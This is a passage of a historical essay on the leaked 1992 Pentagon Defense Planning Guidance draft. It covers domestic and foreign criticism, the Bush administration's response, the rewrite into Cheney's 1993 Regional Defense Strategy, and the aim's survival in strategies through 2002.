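John Steinbruner, who directed foreign policy studies at the Brookings Institution, considered many of the plan's goals laudable but thought it would defeat itself. He expected other countries, including allies, to buy weapons to offset American ones if Washington openly pursued superiority. Senator Robert Byrd, a West Virginia Democrat, similarly called the draft "counterproductive" to the leadership it was meant to preserve. Steinbruner objected to the draft's tone because it advertised the aim of superiority, but he also objected to the aim itself.

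James Schlesinger, a defence secretary in the 1970s who had served presidents of both parties, doubted whether Americans were ready to approve such a role, according to an Associated Press report in the Roanoke Times (1992).

### Germany, Japan and India

Foreign governments complained more specifically that the draft seemed to treat friends as possible rivals. For example, it opposed a European defence arrangement outside NATO. France was leading a campaign, with some success, for Europeans to provide for their own defence. The Pentagon had long defended keeping American troops in Europe, but the Los Angeles Times thought this was the first sign that Washington wanted to permanently rule out a European alliance without the United States.

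Helmut Kohl, the German chancellor, was due to visit Bush two weeks after the leak. The staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign policy for the president, warned Bush on 19 March that Kohl might be displeased by the idea that Washington wanted to block any new superpower, "including German-led Europe". In advice quoted by Brands, they told Bush to admit that the leak "didn't help" and explain that he wanted a stronger and more united Europe. This was true, but it did not address the draft's objection to a separate European defence.

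On 22 March Bush told reporters that he and Kohl agreed there was no substitute for NATO and that a strong American military presence in Europe had to continue, according to the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *The President's News Conference With Chancellor Helmut Kohl of Germany* (1992). Kohl was unlikely to contradict his host in public, but he had no need to endorse the troops so firmly if he feared them. The German government apparently wanted the American protection that the draft offered but disliked appearing on a list of countries to be discouraged.

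American officials retreated more quickly from the draft's remark about Indian "hegemonic aspirations." Lawrence Eagleburger, the deputy secretary of state, told a visiting Indian delegation to disregard it because it did not represent American policy. Other State Department officials complained anonymously that such language damaged relations with rising powers. The Indian commentator Girilal Jain saw the affair more as a sign of confusion than as a threat. In *The weakness of power*, he argued that the Soviet collapse had taken away the only role the United States had known for four decades, and that both the draft and the criticism of it showed the country was looking for a new one.

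### The case for the draft

Charles Krauthammer, a conservative columnist at the Washington Post, made the best-known public defence of the draft. He said the alternative was Japanese aircraft carriers in the Strait of Malacca and a nuclear-armed Germany dominating Europe. Japan receives most of its oil through the strait, which lies between Malaysia and Indonesia, and would need a navy to protect that route if the Americans did not. This was one of the draft's reasons for keeping American forces abroad.

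Krauthammer expected Japan and Germany to arm if American power receded, while Steinbruner expected them to arm if the United States insisted on keeping its superiority. Both could be right to some degree, because an ally may fear abandonment and resent domination at the same time. Krauthammer's prediction had more support in 1992. The Europeans who wanted more independence were not asking the Americans to leave altogether, and Kohl was asking them to stay.

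He was less convincing in treating these as the only two possibilities, because Biden and Tsongas had both proposed a third, a stronger United Nations. A defender of the draft could have pointed to the Gulf War, which the Security Council approved but for which the United States supplied most of the troops. An effective United Nations force would have needed governments to supply its military power, and few besides the United States had shown that they could.

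Pentagon officials defended the draft more simply, saying it contained nothing new. A senior military official told The Christian Science Monitor on 9 March that the draft was related to Cheney's public policy statements. Pete Williams, the Pentagon's spokesman, had his staff collect examples of the overlap.

### The administration's answer

Meanwhile, Williams was trying to distance Cheney from the document. On 9 March he called it a "low-level draft" that neither Cheney nor any other senior official had approved, and he admitted that he hadn't read it. The next day he said it had circulated only among deputy assistant secretaries. Vesser's covering memo, which Tyler had, showed otherwise. Williams could not explain the contradiction when reporters asked about it.

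He also withdrew part of the text, promising that the finished guidance would not propose using American military power to prevent "competitors" from emerging in Western Europe, Asia or the former Soviet Union. He said the Pentagon wanted only to prevent a hostile superpower. He denied that the United States was giving up on collective action or looking for a unilateral role.

Anonymous officials at the White House and the State Department were harsher. One told Tyler that the draft was a "dumb report" that in no way represented American policy. Another said that neither Secretary of State James Baker nor National Security Adviser Brent Scowcroft had seen it, and that both would have to review it before it became policy.

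Bush faced questions on 11 March, the morning after primaries in eight states. In the transcript, the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library's *The President's News Conference* (1992), he asked reporters not to put much emphasis on leaked reports, "particularly ones that I haven't seen", and said he had "even missed the story on it". This is a little hard to believe three days after a front-page story that his own staff were already criticising, although he may have meant that he had not read the article. He did not reject the reported strategy. Asked whether the United States should police the world or rely on collective security, he said it was not a choice of one or the other. He praised the United Nations and said, "we are the leaders, and we must continue to lead."

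Gellman reported on 12 March that Bush broadly supported the thrust of the document. Brands finds the same view in Bush's papers. In a note to his speechwriters on 14 March, Bush wrote that the country must remain "the active leader of the entire world". Baker said in Chicago on 2 April that the United States could not entrust its interests "exclusively to multilateral institutions".

Scowcroft's view is harder to determine. Lobe writes that Scowcroft and Baker insisted on toning the draft down, and Scowcroft later called it "arrogant". Brands finds no sign that Scowcroft's staff objected to the basic ideas at the time, and notes that Scowcroft made this criticism after falling out with Cheney over the 2003 Iraq war. Scowcroft was angry about the leak in 1992, so he probably disliked the tone then too, but there is little evidence that he opposed the policy.

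### Substance, wording or the election

The election made the criticism louder. Buchanan was taking about 30 percent of the vote in some Republican primaries, and the Democrats were competing to offer the largest defence cuts. Brands observes that people in these contests were among the draft's harshest critics, and that Clinton as president followed a broadly similar policy. But the election does not explain all of the criticism, since Byrd, Steinbruner and the foreign diplomats were not running for office. The candidates might also have kept criticising the draft for longer if they had cared mainly about using it against Bush, but Marcy complained on 19 March that politicians and the press were already letting the subject drop.

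There is good evidence that the draft's wording mattered. In January 1992 the Joint Chiefs had adopted a strategy of being able to "forestall any potential adversary from competing militarily with the United States", and Powell had told Congress that the country should not abandon its position as the only superpower. Neither caused a comparable uproar. The diplomatic historian John Lewis Gaddis told a reporter that he was a little surprised anyone would put such a thing on paper. Marcy, who despised the policy, and Brands, who thinks it was reasonable, agree that much of the criticism was about the draft's bluntness.

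But the Joint Chiefs had written only of an "adversary", while the February draft's looser wording covered allies as well. To a German or Japanese reader, this was a substantive difference. Williams seems to have understood this, since the main thing he added when he retreated was the word "hostile".

The American critics disagreed with the Pentagon about who should keep the peace and how much it should cost. No one prominent in the debate argued that the United States should accept a new hostile superpower on the Soviet scale, so the first objective, read narrowly, met little opposition. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Lone Superpower* (1992), the controversy eased in May, when someone leaked a much milder revision to the Washington Post.

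## The rewrite, March 1992 to January 1993

When the Pentagon's spokesman disowned parts of the February draft on 10 March, Tyler called it a "tactical withdrawal". Libby and his staff then rewrote the draft, producing at least five dated versions before Cheney signed the guidance on 22 May. They mostly cut wording that had embarrassed the administration and kept the ideas that Cheney wanted.

Some of the milder vocabulary predated the uproar over the leak. The draft prepared for Libby on 29 February, a week before the leak, still aimed to prevent a "new rival", but the National Security Archive found that it also introduced the idea of "strategic depth". The argument was that serious danger was distant because the United States faced no hostile alliance and no hostile, undemocratic government controlled a region that mattered to it. Keeping that danger distant would cost less than pushing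 it back later. This argument could justify the same forces without mentioning rivals. The phrase "hostile, non-democratic power", which became the drafters' usual term for the enemy, already appears in the February text that The New York Times printed.

### Libby's drafts for Cheney

On 17 March Vesser sent Libby a new version with comments from offices around the Pentagon. This version dropped the objective of preventing a new rival, replaced "rival" with "hostile power", and replaced the "preeminent responsibility" for righting selected wrongs with "U.S. leadership". Mann later called these changes euphemisms and found most of the original ideas still in place. But the new version put more weight on missile defence and raised the possibility of abandoning the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to limit such defences.

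Libby sent Cheney the next version on 20 March, describing it as "near to an unclassified text as possible in this stage of drafting". He had moved the instructions on what the services should buy into separate attachments.

Libby's covering memorandum answered the charge that the February draft favoured acting alone. He and Wolfowitz proposed language he called "more defensible", under which the United States would plan forces able to act in a major crisis even "where very few others are with us". Libby expected Washington to have at least the political support of a few countries in any major contingency, so this milder wording would have covered every case he thought realistic.

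Cheney seems to have wanted more than the previous draft offered, as Libby told him that the version of 26 March responded "more fully" to his guidance. It added wording about working with allies, but it also said that the United States must be ready to protect its interests "with only limited additional help, or even alone, if necessary". By Libby's reasoning six days earlier, the last words were unnecessary. The National Security Archive found that Libby and Wolfowitz took care to match Cheney's preferences on this subject.

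The claim became firmer again before publication. In the March text, a future president would need the option "to act to protect our critical interests" if other countries were slow to react. *Defense Strategy for the 1990s* (Cheney, 1993), the unclassified Regional Defense Strategy, made this the option "to act independently to protect" those interests.

Also on 26 March, Vesser, who had circulated the February draft, went through it looking for passages worth saving. He wanted Libby to restore the definition of a critical region and a section on arms control, which proposed regional agreements and new methods to slow the spread of weapons of mass destruction. He made a second list of passages that Libby had "properly deleted" or recast.

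According to a paper of 14 April, the officials still disagreed about the balance between acting alone and acting with others, the role of allies, and whether to extend alliances into eastern Europe.

### The White House edits and Cheney's signature

In March an anonymous official complained that neither Baker nor Scowcroft had seen the draft. On 16 April Libby's office sent a new version, on an eyes-only basis, to Dennis Ross, who ran policy planning at the State Department, and Admiral Donald Pilling of the National Security Council staff. The version in the Department of Defense's *Defense Planning Guidance, FY 1994-1999* (1992) still opened with the same sentences as the February draft.

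Pilling returned his staff's comments on 23 April. Some brought the text into line with speeches Bush was about to give. Others expanded the passages on American leadership and multilateral action, or dealt with oil supplies and regional arms control. The April draft still said that the ability to rebuild American forces would show that "no potential rival" could easily gain military predominance. The National Security Archive suggests that the drafters thought such language permissible in a classified document. But Cheney published the same sentence the following January, so the drafters must have thought it harmless in public too, at least at the end of a paragraph about force reductions.

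In early May Wolfowitz sent the guidance to Cheney and Atwood, with footnotes recording objections from various offices. On both 5 and 13 May he called it "rather hard-hitting" and assured them that it kept "the substance you liked" in the February draft. In March Williams had told reporters that no senior official had approved the February draft. That may have been formally true, but Wolfowitz plainly believed that Cheney had liked it. Powell approved the guidance, and Cheney signed it on 22 May. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Cheney publicly disavowed a go-it-alone strategy that day but said that collective security "does not happen automatically".

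Two days later the New York Times reported in a headline that the Pentagon had dropped its goal of blocking new superpowers. The officials who briefed the press that weekend encouraged this reading, telling the Los Angeles Times that they had tried to curb language suggesting that the United States should stand alone as a superpower and resist competitors. But one of them added that "there should be at most one superpower", which was the original objective.

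The headline and Wolfowitz's assurance cannot both be right, and both sources had motives. The officials who spoke to reporters wanted to end the controversy. Wolfowitz had a reason to play down the changes because he wanted a signature from Cheney, who had liked the first version. The drafts themselves are better evidence of how much changed.

### The two texts compared

The National Security Archive suggests that publication became a low priority during Bush's re-election campaign. Cheney released the unclassified version only in the administration's last month. In the table, the February wording comes from the New York Times excerpts, Vesser's copy and the National Security Archive, and the January wording comes from Cheney's unclassified version.

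| Subject | February 1992 draft | Regional Defense Strategy, January 1993 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | First objective: "to prevent the re-emergence of a new rival" on the Soviet scale. Deter possible competitors from seeking even a larger regional role. | Third of four goals: stop hostile powers dominating critical regions and so "strengthen the barriers against the reemergence of a global threat". | Reworded; the clause on competitors' aspirations dropped |
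| American responsibility | "Pre-eminent responsibility" for dealing with selected wrongs that threaten the United States, its allies or friends, or international stability. | Ability to deal selectively with problems that threaten American interests. Allies should do their share, and sometimes lead, where their own interests are at stake. | Reworded and narrowed |
| Allies | Discourage advanced industrial nations from challenging American leadership. Prevent "European-only security arrangements" that would undermine NATO. | Second goal: strengthen and extend alliances. Preserve NATO as the primary instrument of Western defence, with its integrated command. | Both warnings dropped; NATO's leading role kept |
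| Acting alone | Be ready to act independently when "collective action cannot be orchestrated". | Prefer a collective response, but act independently if support is "sluggish or inadequate". | Kept, with more stress on collective action |
| Critical regions | Western Europe, East Asia, former Soviet territory and Southwest Asia, whose resources could "generate global power". | Europe, East Asia, the Middle East and Persian Gulf, and Latin America, where undemocratic control could create "a significant threat to our security". | Reworded, with a looser test |
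| Reconstitution | A potential rival "could not hope to quickly or easily gain a predominant military position". | "No potential rival could quickly or easily gain a predominant military position." | Kept, almost word for word |
| Technology | "Relentless pursuit" of innovation, to stay ahead of potential competitors. | A "decisive lead" in critical technologies, with American forces to "dominate the military-technological revolution". | Kept, in firmer words |

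More of the original objective survived than the first row shows. Two pages after the list of goals, Cheney wrote that the strategy would help to "preclude the emergence of a hostile power" posing a global threat "comparable to the one the Soviet Union presented". This is the February objective with "preclude" in place of "prevent" and "hostile power" in place of "rival". The Pentagon had retained the goal but moved it down the list and described it as a benefit of keeping critical regions in friendly hands.

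The new test for critical regions is, if anything, broader than the old one. Latin America did not meet the old test, because no government could have built another Soviet Union from its resources, and the February draft listed it only among "important interests". Under the January text, a region qualifies if undemocratic control of it could produce a significant threat, a test that many more places would meet. The January text also drops the separate entry for the former Soviet Union and places Russia and Ukraine under Europe.

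Several regional passages changed in tone more than in substance. The passage on Europe now described NATO as the channel for American "engagement" rather than "influence". In the passage on the Pacific, "a military power of the first magnitude" became "a significant military presence". The aim of remaining the "predominant outside power" in the Gulf disappeared, but Cheney called for a larger American presence there than before the 1991 war.

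Other changes went further. The January text omits the reference to Indian "hegemonic aspirations" and calls for "constructive, cooperative relations" with India and Pakistan, though it still calls for both to give up their nuclear weapons programmes. The February draft had floated security commitments for eastern Europe, but Cheney offered only military contacts and help in reforming the region's armed forces. Officials were still debating alliances in eastern Europe in mid-April, so this change looks like the result of a policy dispute that the more cautious side won.

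The published excerpts from February do not name China. The January version proposes to "advance our relations" with China on a realistic basis while making sure that Taiwan could defend itself. The passage does not describe China as a future superpower, and Cheney cited a forecast that the combined economies of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations would be over $100 billion larger than China's by the end of the century.

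The January text was also more specific about how to keep a technological lead on a shrinking budget. Cheney described cuts of more than a million military and civilian personnel and put defence spending at its lowest share of national output since before Pearl Harbor. He proposed to develop and test new weapons thoroughly but mass-produce few of them, because the United States no longer had to keep pace with Soviet weapons programmes. He ranked readiness and adequate numbers first, and research well above buying new equipment. The services would still have to field enough new weapons to learn how to fight with them, which limited the savings. He also wanted export controls, coordinated with allies, to limit the spread of dangerous weapons rather than to slow a competitor's general progress.

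Cheney acknowledged that reconstitution, the rebuilding of American forces, could itself provoke a rival. He wanted early measures that would show resolve but that Washington could stop or reverse without leaving itself exposed. He did not say what those measures would be.

### The argument for leadership

The main new argument in the Regional Defense Strategy was meant to reconcile acting alone with acting together. Most governments have some interest in stopping aggression, but joining a fight in the hope that others will follow is dangerous, so they may all wait and no one resists. A country strong enough to act alone can break this deadlock, because the rest then know that someone capable will be fighting beside them. Cheney cited the 1930s, when no strong power led the resistance to Fascism, as a failure and the Gulf War as a success. On this reasoning, the United States needed the ability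 to act alone even in crises where it would never have to use it.

This is a better case for unilateral strength than the February draft made, because it explains why a government that sincerely prefers coalitions might still want forces that do not depend on them. But the other members of a coalition would have no say over when the leader goes ahead without them. Cheney also refused to let critical American interests depend only on international bodies that countries with "very different" interests could block. He must have been thinking mainly of the veto in the United Nations Security Council. Little of this would have satisfied Biden and Tsongas, who had wanted a stronger United Nations.

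Steinbruner had warned that open superiority would lead other countries to arm. Cheney answered that American belief in democracy and human rights gave others confidence that American power threatened no one's peaceful progress. That was probably true of Germany and Japan, but he offered no evidence that governments without American protection shared that confidence.

### How much changed

Hal Brands argues that the published strategy restated the February draft in different words, and that the administration broadly affirmed the draft's ideas in its final months. History News Network's summary of the declassified papers, *Declassified Studies from Cheney Pentagon Show Push for U.S. Military Predominance*, likewise says that the January text "used different wording to affirm the same policies". In July 1992, Air & Space Forces Magazine, which liked the original draft, wrote that the critics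 were celebrating a victory that had only pushed the issue out of public view.

A serious counterargument is that the rewrite changed the treatment of allies in ways that could affect policy. The February draft sought to discourage advanced industrial nations from challenging American leadership, and a German reader could count his own country among them. In Cheney's Regional Defense Strategy, the enemy is nearly always hostile and undemocratic, which Germany and Japan were not. If Japan had wanted a larger navy to protect its shipping, as Krauthammer had feared, an American official could have read the February draft as a reason to object. The Regional Defense Strategy instead called for encouraging Japan to increase its defences "prudently", and gave the protection of sea approaches as an example of a welcome contribution.

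The narrower responsibility also mattered. Buchanan had complained that the draft gave allies a blank cheque, whereas the January text expected them to do their share and sometimes lead. Allies could cite its stated preference for collective action if a later president chose to act alone, though a document Cheney published weeks before leaving office was unlikely to bind anyone for long.

But Cheney still wanted to avoid the "renationalization of security policies", meaning a return to separate national defences. He also rejected a return to a world of several military powers balancing one another. Allies could do more, but within arrangements that the United States led. A Western Europe that defended itself without Washington would have conflicted with the January strategy as much as with the February draft, even though Cheney no longer proposed to prevent it.

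The texts therefore support Brands on hostile powers, the ability to act alone, reconstitution and technology. The critics won some concessions on friendly states. The Pentagon withdrew the language that had caused the most offence and, for India, the policy too. It is hard to tell how much the change about allies mattered. If the drafters had never regarded Germany and Japan as military threats, as the Pentagon claimed in March, the rewrite corrected careless wording, but if they had, it may not have changed their minds. Both versions rested on the Base Force, so the rewrite did little to change what the services would buy.

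### Declassification and the public version

For fifteen years after January 1993, anyone comparing the two versions had to rely on newspaper excerpts for the earlier one. The papers that the National Security Archive published in February 2008 were fuller but still censored. The censors left the sentence about preventing a new rival legible. They blacked out the passages on European-only arrangements, on remaining a first-rank power in the Pacific, and on aiming nuclear weapons at what Russian leaders valued, although the New York Times had printed all three in 1992. The Archive restored most of the country names and other words missing from the April draft by copying them from the Regional Defense Strategy, which Cheney had published.

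Tom Blanton, the Archive's director, accused the Pentagon of hiding embarrassing material and pointed out that "embarrassment is not a legal basis for secrecy". A wish to avoid embarrassment could explain the cut about Europe, but not why the reviewers released the most embarrassing sentence. The Archive's other explanation, that a country's name looks sensitive simply because it appears in a secret document, fits the cuts in the April draft better. The reviewers may never have compared the draft with what the Pentagon had already published.

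The Archive took the remaining cuts to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which can overrule government departments on secrecy. The panel ruled on papers including the Army's comments on the guidance and a memorandum about "lend-lease" options for surplus equipment. Cheney's published text may reflect the lend-lease idea in its remark that stored weapons might be useful to a friendly country facing a major threat. The Black Vault says the panel first released the heavily censored scenario annex in 2008, but the National Archives list puts the ruling in fiscal year 2012, and 2008 is the year in the case number. The list does not include the guidance that Cheney signed in May 1992, so any comparison still depends on the drafts and the version he published.

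The Regional Defense Strategy says plainly that the Pentagon would rely on superior technology, rebuild its forces if a global threat returned, and be ready to act alone. It gives a poor idea of whom the planners had worried about, because it drops their concern over allies and India. It also puts the expected warning of a major threat only at "several years or more", while Cheney's planners were working with seven or eight. The leaked draft misled by suggesting too much, since it pointed towards security commitments in eastern Europe that the published strategy does not make.

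## The same aim in later American strategies, 1993 to 2002

Bill Clinton became president in January 1993, the month Cheney published the Regional Defense Strategy. Clinton had promised deep military cuts, and Wolfowitz, Libby and Khalilzad, the men behind the 1992 guidance, all left the Pentagon. The aim of preventing a rival seems to have survived their departure. In September 1993 Clinton's national security adviser, Anthony Lake, described the United States as the "dominant power" of the era and said it should act alone when that served its purpose.

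### Two wars at once

In March 1993 Les Aspin, Clinton's first defense secretary, ordered a review of the whole military. Aspin (1993), in *Report on the Bottom-Up Review*, listed four kinds of danger: weapons of mass destruction, aggression by regional powers and other regional conflicts, the failure of democratic reform in the former Soviet Union and elsewhere, and a weak American economy. He did not list a new superpower, and he thought the economic danger was perhaps the most important.

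Aspin wanted forces able to fight and win two major regional wars at nearly the same time, with allies. His main reason was deterrence. If the United States were busy in the Persian Gulf, for example, North Korea might think it could attack the South without an American response. He told the International Institute for Strategic Studies that September that "we can and we will" respond, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Aspin Sketches 'Two-Conflict' Battle Strategy*.

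Aspin's second reason was closer to the 1992 guidance. He wrote that forces for two wars would be a hedge against a future enemy that proved stronger than expected because it had better weapons or tactics or had formed a coalition. A country that can beat Iraq and North Korea together can use all of those forces against one larger opponent. Aspin also wanted to keep the means to rebuild a larger military if an authoritarian Russia, the only potential rival he named, tried to recover its empire. The 1992 guidance had called this reconstitution. But he presented these measures as insurance in case a rival appeared, while the February draft went further and aimed to stop countries from trying to become rivals.

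Aspin had not intended to keep so much. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he and Clinton announced large spending cuts before anyone had studied how they would affect the forces, and the first analysis called for a bigger military than the budget could pay for. Aspin then proposed "win-hold-win", in which American forces would win one war while holding off the second enemy until reinforcements arrived. Critics attacked the idea, and he adopted the two-war standard. The Los Angeles Times (1993) observed that the ability to fight two wars was much what the previous administration would have sought. Clinton's Pentagon had kept Cheney's goal but planned forces well below the Base Force to meet it, although the Marine Corps got 174,000 people, about 15,000 more than the Base Force plan had allowed.

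The GAO, the audit agency of Congress, later examined the review but did not assess the Pentagon's reasons for choosing two wars, so it is hard to say how much the choice rested on analysis. The retreat from win-hold-win suggests that politics mattered, since giving up the second war looked like giving up part of the country's position in the world. By 1997 the standard was partly a matter of status. During the Pentagon's first Quadrennial Defense Review that year, which Congress requires every four years, its planners openly called the two-war capability the "sine qua non of a superpower".

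That year, the Los Angeles Times commentary *A Military Strategy That Doesn't Add Up* called the new review disappointingly similar to existing policy. The Pentagon planned to buy three types of advanced fighter even though no other country could compete in the air. The drafters of the 1992 guidance would have counted that lack of competition as a success, but Clinton's officials did not usually defend their purchases as a way to prevent rivals, and without that argument the three fighters were hard to justify.

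### Full spectrum dominance

In 1996 the Joint Chiefs of Staff published *Joint Vision 2010*, which described how they wanted American forces to fight in the next century. Its goal was "full spectrum dominance", the ability to prevail in any kind of operation, from disaster relief and peacekeeping to a major war. The chiefs expected to achieve it with precision weapons, faster movement, better protection and supply, and above all better information than the enemy had. They did not ask for a particular number of divisions or ships.

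The phrase referred to superiority in whatever operation American forces undertook, and had little to do with which countries should be allowed to grow strong. Critics have often read it as a plan for world domination, and it does sound more ambitious than anything in the February draft. Such superiority did make dissuasion easier, because a rival can invest cheaply in an area where the leading military is weak, but if there is no weak area, the rival has to match it across the board.

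Clinton's officials could be as blunt as the 1992 drafters in a crisis. China held military exercises and missile tests near Taiwan in 1995 and 1996, and Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. William Perry, his second defense secretary, said the ships would remind Beijing that "the premier military power in the Western Pacific is the United States". The remark resembles the February draft's goal of remaining a power "of the first magnitude" in the region, but it caused no scandal in Washington.

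American military spending fell to about 3 percent of national output by the late 1990s, but most other countries cut theirs faster. The United States still accounted for roughly 35 to 40 percent of the world total, so for most of the decade it could keep its lead while spending less.

### *Rebuilding America's Defenses*

The journalist William Kristol and others founded the Project for the New American Century, a small advocacy group, in the spring of 1997 to promote American global leadership. Cheney, Wolfowitz, Libby and Khalilzad signed its founding statement, as did Donald Rumsfeld, who became defense secretary in 2001. The signatories wanted to "shape circumstances before crises emerge" and to meet threats early, which could mean alliances and forward bases as easily as a first strike. Militarist Monitor quotes this passage and describes the statement as calling for preemptive action,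 like the 1992 draft, but the passage is milder than that description.

The group's best-known publication, *Rebuilding America's Defenses*, came out in September 2000, two months before the presidential election. Donnelly (2000), its principal author, wrote that the project built on the strategy of Cheney's Pentagon. He described the leaked guidance, which he misnamed the "Defense Policy Guidance", as a "blueprint" for keeping American pre-eminence and preventing the rise of a great-power rival. He thought eight years of experience had changed the military requirements but left the basic tenets sound. Responsible Statecraft (2021), an online magazine critical of American interventionism, says that the report drew in major part on the 1992 draft, and it is right about the aim.

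Donnelly departed from the draft on method. Cheney's planners had counted on years of warning, which allowed them to shrink the military. Donnelly attacked the idea of a "strategic pause", in which the country could relax until the next great challenger appeared. He argued that other states had used the 1990s to expand their influence and that an American peace would not preserve itself. His argument implies that the United States must pay for superiority every year, even when no rival is in sight.

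Donnelly therefore wanted a military that could defend the American homeland, win several large wars at once, carry out long-term policing duties in places such as the Balkans, and adopt new technology, all at the same time. Active-duty strength would rise from 1.4 million to 1.6 million, roughly the Base Force level. Spending would rise from under 3 percent of national output to between 3.5 and 3.8 percent, with $15 billion to $20 billion added each year. Half a percentage point of an economy of about $10 trillion is $50 billion, so the yearly increases would have had to accumulate to reach that target. Donnelly also wanted to save money by cancelling the Joint Strike Fighter, a new aircraft carrier and the Crusader howitzer, because he thought they improved too little on what the services already had.

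He expected the main competition to move from Europe to East Asia, and he named China as a possible rival, which the published excerpts of the February draft had not done.

Wolfowitz, Libby and Shulsky are all on the list of participants, which includes anyone who attended at least one meeting or contributed a paper. Donnelly notes that the report does not necessarily represent the participants' views. The list is good evidence that these men still discussed strategy together in the late 1990s, but not that they endorsed particular proposals.

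### Dissuasion as public policy

George W. Bush took office in January 2001 with Cheney as vice president and Libby as Cheney's chief of staff. Wolfowitz became deputy secretary of defense under Rumsfeld, and Khalilzad joined the National Security Council staff. The Pentagon published its Quadrennial Defense Review on 30 September 2001, but officials had written most of it before the 11 September attacks.

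The 2001 review gave the military four goals: to assure allies, dissuade future military competition, deter threats, and defeat any enemy if deterrence failed. The February draft had sought the second goal through superior force, and the review now listed it separately from deterrence. Rumsfeld's review also counted keeping hostile powers from dominating Europe, Northeast Asia, the East Asian coast, and the Middle East and Southwest Asia as an enduring national interest. It warned that a military competitor with a "formidable resource base" might emerge in Asia, and few readers can have doubted that this meant China. The reasoning follows the 1992 test for a critical region quite closely, except that the potential competitor already held the resources within its own borders.

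They demanded less of American forces than Aspin had in one respect. The forces should be able to defeat two attackers in overlapping wars but win a complete victory, possibly including occupation, over only one. Planners would also build the forces around the methods an enemy might use, such as missiles or attacks on satellites, instead of around particular enemies.

On 1 June 2002 Bush told graduating cadets at West Point that the United States intended to keep its military strength "beyond challenge" and so make arms races pointless. This remark concerned great powers, which he hoped would compete through trade instead. He also said that if the country waited for threats to "fully materialize", it would "have waited too long", referring to terrorists and to dictators with weapons of mass destruction.

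Both ideas appeared in the *National Security Strategy of the United States of America*, which George W. Bush signed on 17 September 2002. In it he pledged to keep American forces strong enough to "dissuade potential adversaries from pursuing a military build-up" in the hope of surpassing or equalling American power. The February 1992 draft of the Defense Planning Guidance had called for deterring "potential competitors from even aspiring to a larger regional or global role".

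Bush's version was narrower in two ways. It referred to "adversaries" rather than "competitors", which left out allies, as the 1992 rewrite had done. It also covered only a military build-up, while the draft had covered an aspiration, which a country might pursue through trade or diplomacy. But the 1992 objective concerned a threat on the Soviet scale, and the Soviet Union had been roughly equal to the United States only in military terms, and arguably not in all of those. Bush did not want an adversary to match American military power at all. He published this aim under his own signature, whereas ten years earlier his father had told reporters that he had not read a similar sentence.

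The treatment of particular countries changed more. The February draft described allies seeking a larger role as a problem, but Bush encouraged Japan to continue "forging a leading role in regional and global affairs". He also welcomed European efforts at a common defence identity, as long as NATO could prepare for them through close consultation. The draft had called for discouraging India's "hegemonic aspirations", but Bush called India a "growing world power" with which the United States had common interests. He welcomed a strong and prosperous China too, but told its leaders that they were following an "outdated path" by pursuing advanced weapons that could threaten their neighbours. The United States was also pursuing advanced weapons and had no plans to stop. Bush would have answered that American strength protected others, as Cheney had written in 1993.

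Bush gave no figures for the size of the forces. He asked for bases beyond Western Europe and Northeast Asia, long-range precision weapons, better remote sensing and troops who could deploy quickly to places that planners had hardly considered, like Afghanistan before the war. Dissuasion remained official policy in the Department of Defense's *National Defense Strategy of the United States of America* (2005), where "dissuade potential adversaries" is a heading.

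### Influence or shared belief

Militarist Monitor quotes the judgement that the February draft's authors were "back in key positions" and that their vision seemed to be reviving. A link between the draft and the strategy of 2002 would be convincing if the same people wrote the later documents, if those documents repeated the draft's wording, and if the draft led governments to choose policies they would not otherwise have chosen. The evidence on these three points is mixed.

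The overlap in people is strong after 2000 and weak before it. Aspin's political appointees had not worked for Cheney, but Powell, the architect of the Base Force, remained chairman of the Joint Chiefs until the end of September 1993 and was still in office when Aspin decided to plan for two wars. Cheney had already told the services to prepare for two regional wars in his final guidance of May 1992. Continuity in 1993 seems to have come more through the military staff than through Wolfowitz's policy office. Even the 2002 strategy is less directly connected to the 1992 guidance than the overlap suggests. Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, oversaw the strategy, and Philip Zelikow, a historian, did much of the drafting. Both had served on the elder Bush's National Security Council staff, where they worked on German reunification and not on the Pentagon's guidance.

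Presidents appoint people whose opinions they like, so the list of names also doesn't show whether Cheney and Wolfowitz persuaded Bush to adopt a strategy of primacy or whether he appointed them because he already wanted one.

Donnelly cites the draft by name, and his phrase "zones of democratic peace" is plainly borrowed from the draft's democratic "zone of peace". The evidence of borrowing is weaker for the famous sentence of 2002. Its closest ancestor is probably the Joint Chiefs' strategy of January 1992, which was also limited to potential adversaries and military competition. That strategy came before the February draft and from a different office, so both documents look like products of a common way of thinking.

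The hardest test is policy, and Donnelly's list is detailed enough to compare with what the government did. By the end of 2002, active-duty strength was still about 1.4 million. The Pentagon had awarded the main contract for the Joint Strike Fighter in October 2001 and was continuing with the new carrier. Rumsfeld cancelled the Crusader in May 2002, but many people outside Donnelly's group also thought it too heavy for modern war. Military spending rose sharply after September 2001, as Donnelly had wanted, but the attacks are enough to explain the increase.

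The 1992 guidance is more likely to have influenced missile defence policy. In March 1992 Libby's office had raised the possibility of abandoning the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, Donnelly wanted a worldwide system, and Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the treaty. But Ronald Reagan had championed missile defence in 1983, and many Republicans had disliked the treaty for years. Another Republican president might well have withdrawn without any of the officials involved in the 1992 guidance.

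The shared-belief explanation, which Brands favours, therefore accounts almost completely for the period from 1993 to 1997. Clinton's officials needed to justify a military that could reach any critical region, the United States had no equal, and they saw little reason to encourage one. Direct influence is clear for the report of 2000. In 2001 and 2002 the drafters probably helped to make dissuasion an explicit goal, but the government would probably have kept American superiority without them. Not everyone shared the belief. Jeane Kirkpatrick, Reagan's former ambassador to the United Nations, wrote in 1990 that America could give up the "dubious benefits" of superpower status and become a normal country, but people who held that view rarely ran the Pentagon.

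The 2002 strategy also had a source unrelated to rivals, the fight against terrorism after 11 September. Spencer (2002) described the document as rooted in that fight in *The New National Security Strategy*, an analysis for the conservative Heritage Foundation, and most of the text supports him. Bush wrote that the country was now "threatened less by conquering states than we are by failing ones", and a failing state could hardly become a peer competitor. Removing the sentence about dissuasion would not have changed the rest of the strategy much.

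### Preventing a peer and preventive war

Writers often use the name "Wolfowitz Doctrine" for both the February draft and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which conflates two policies that both involve the word "prevent."

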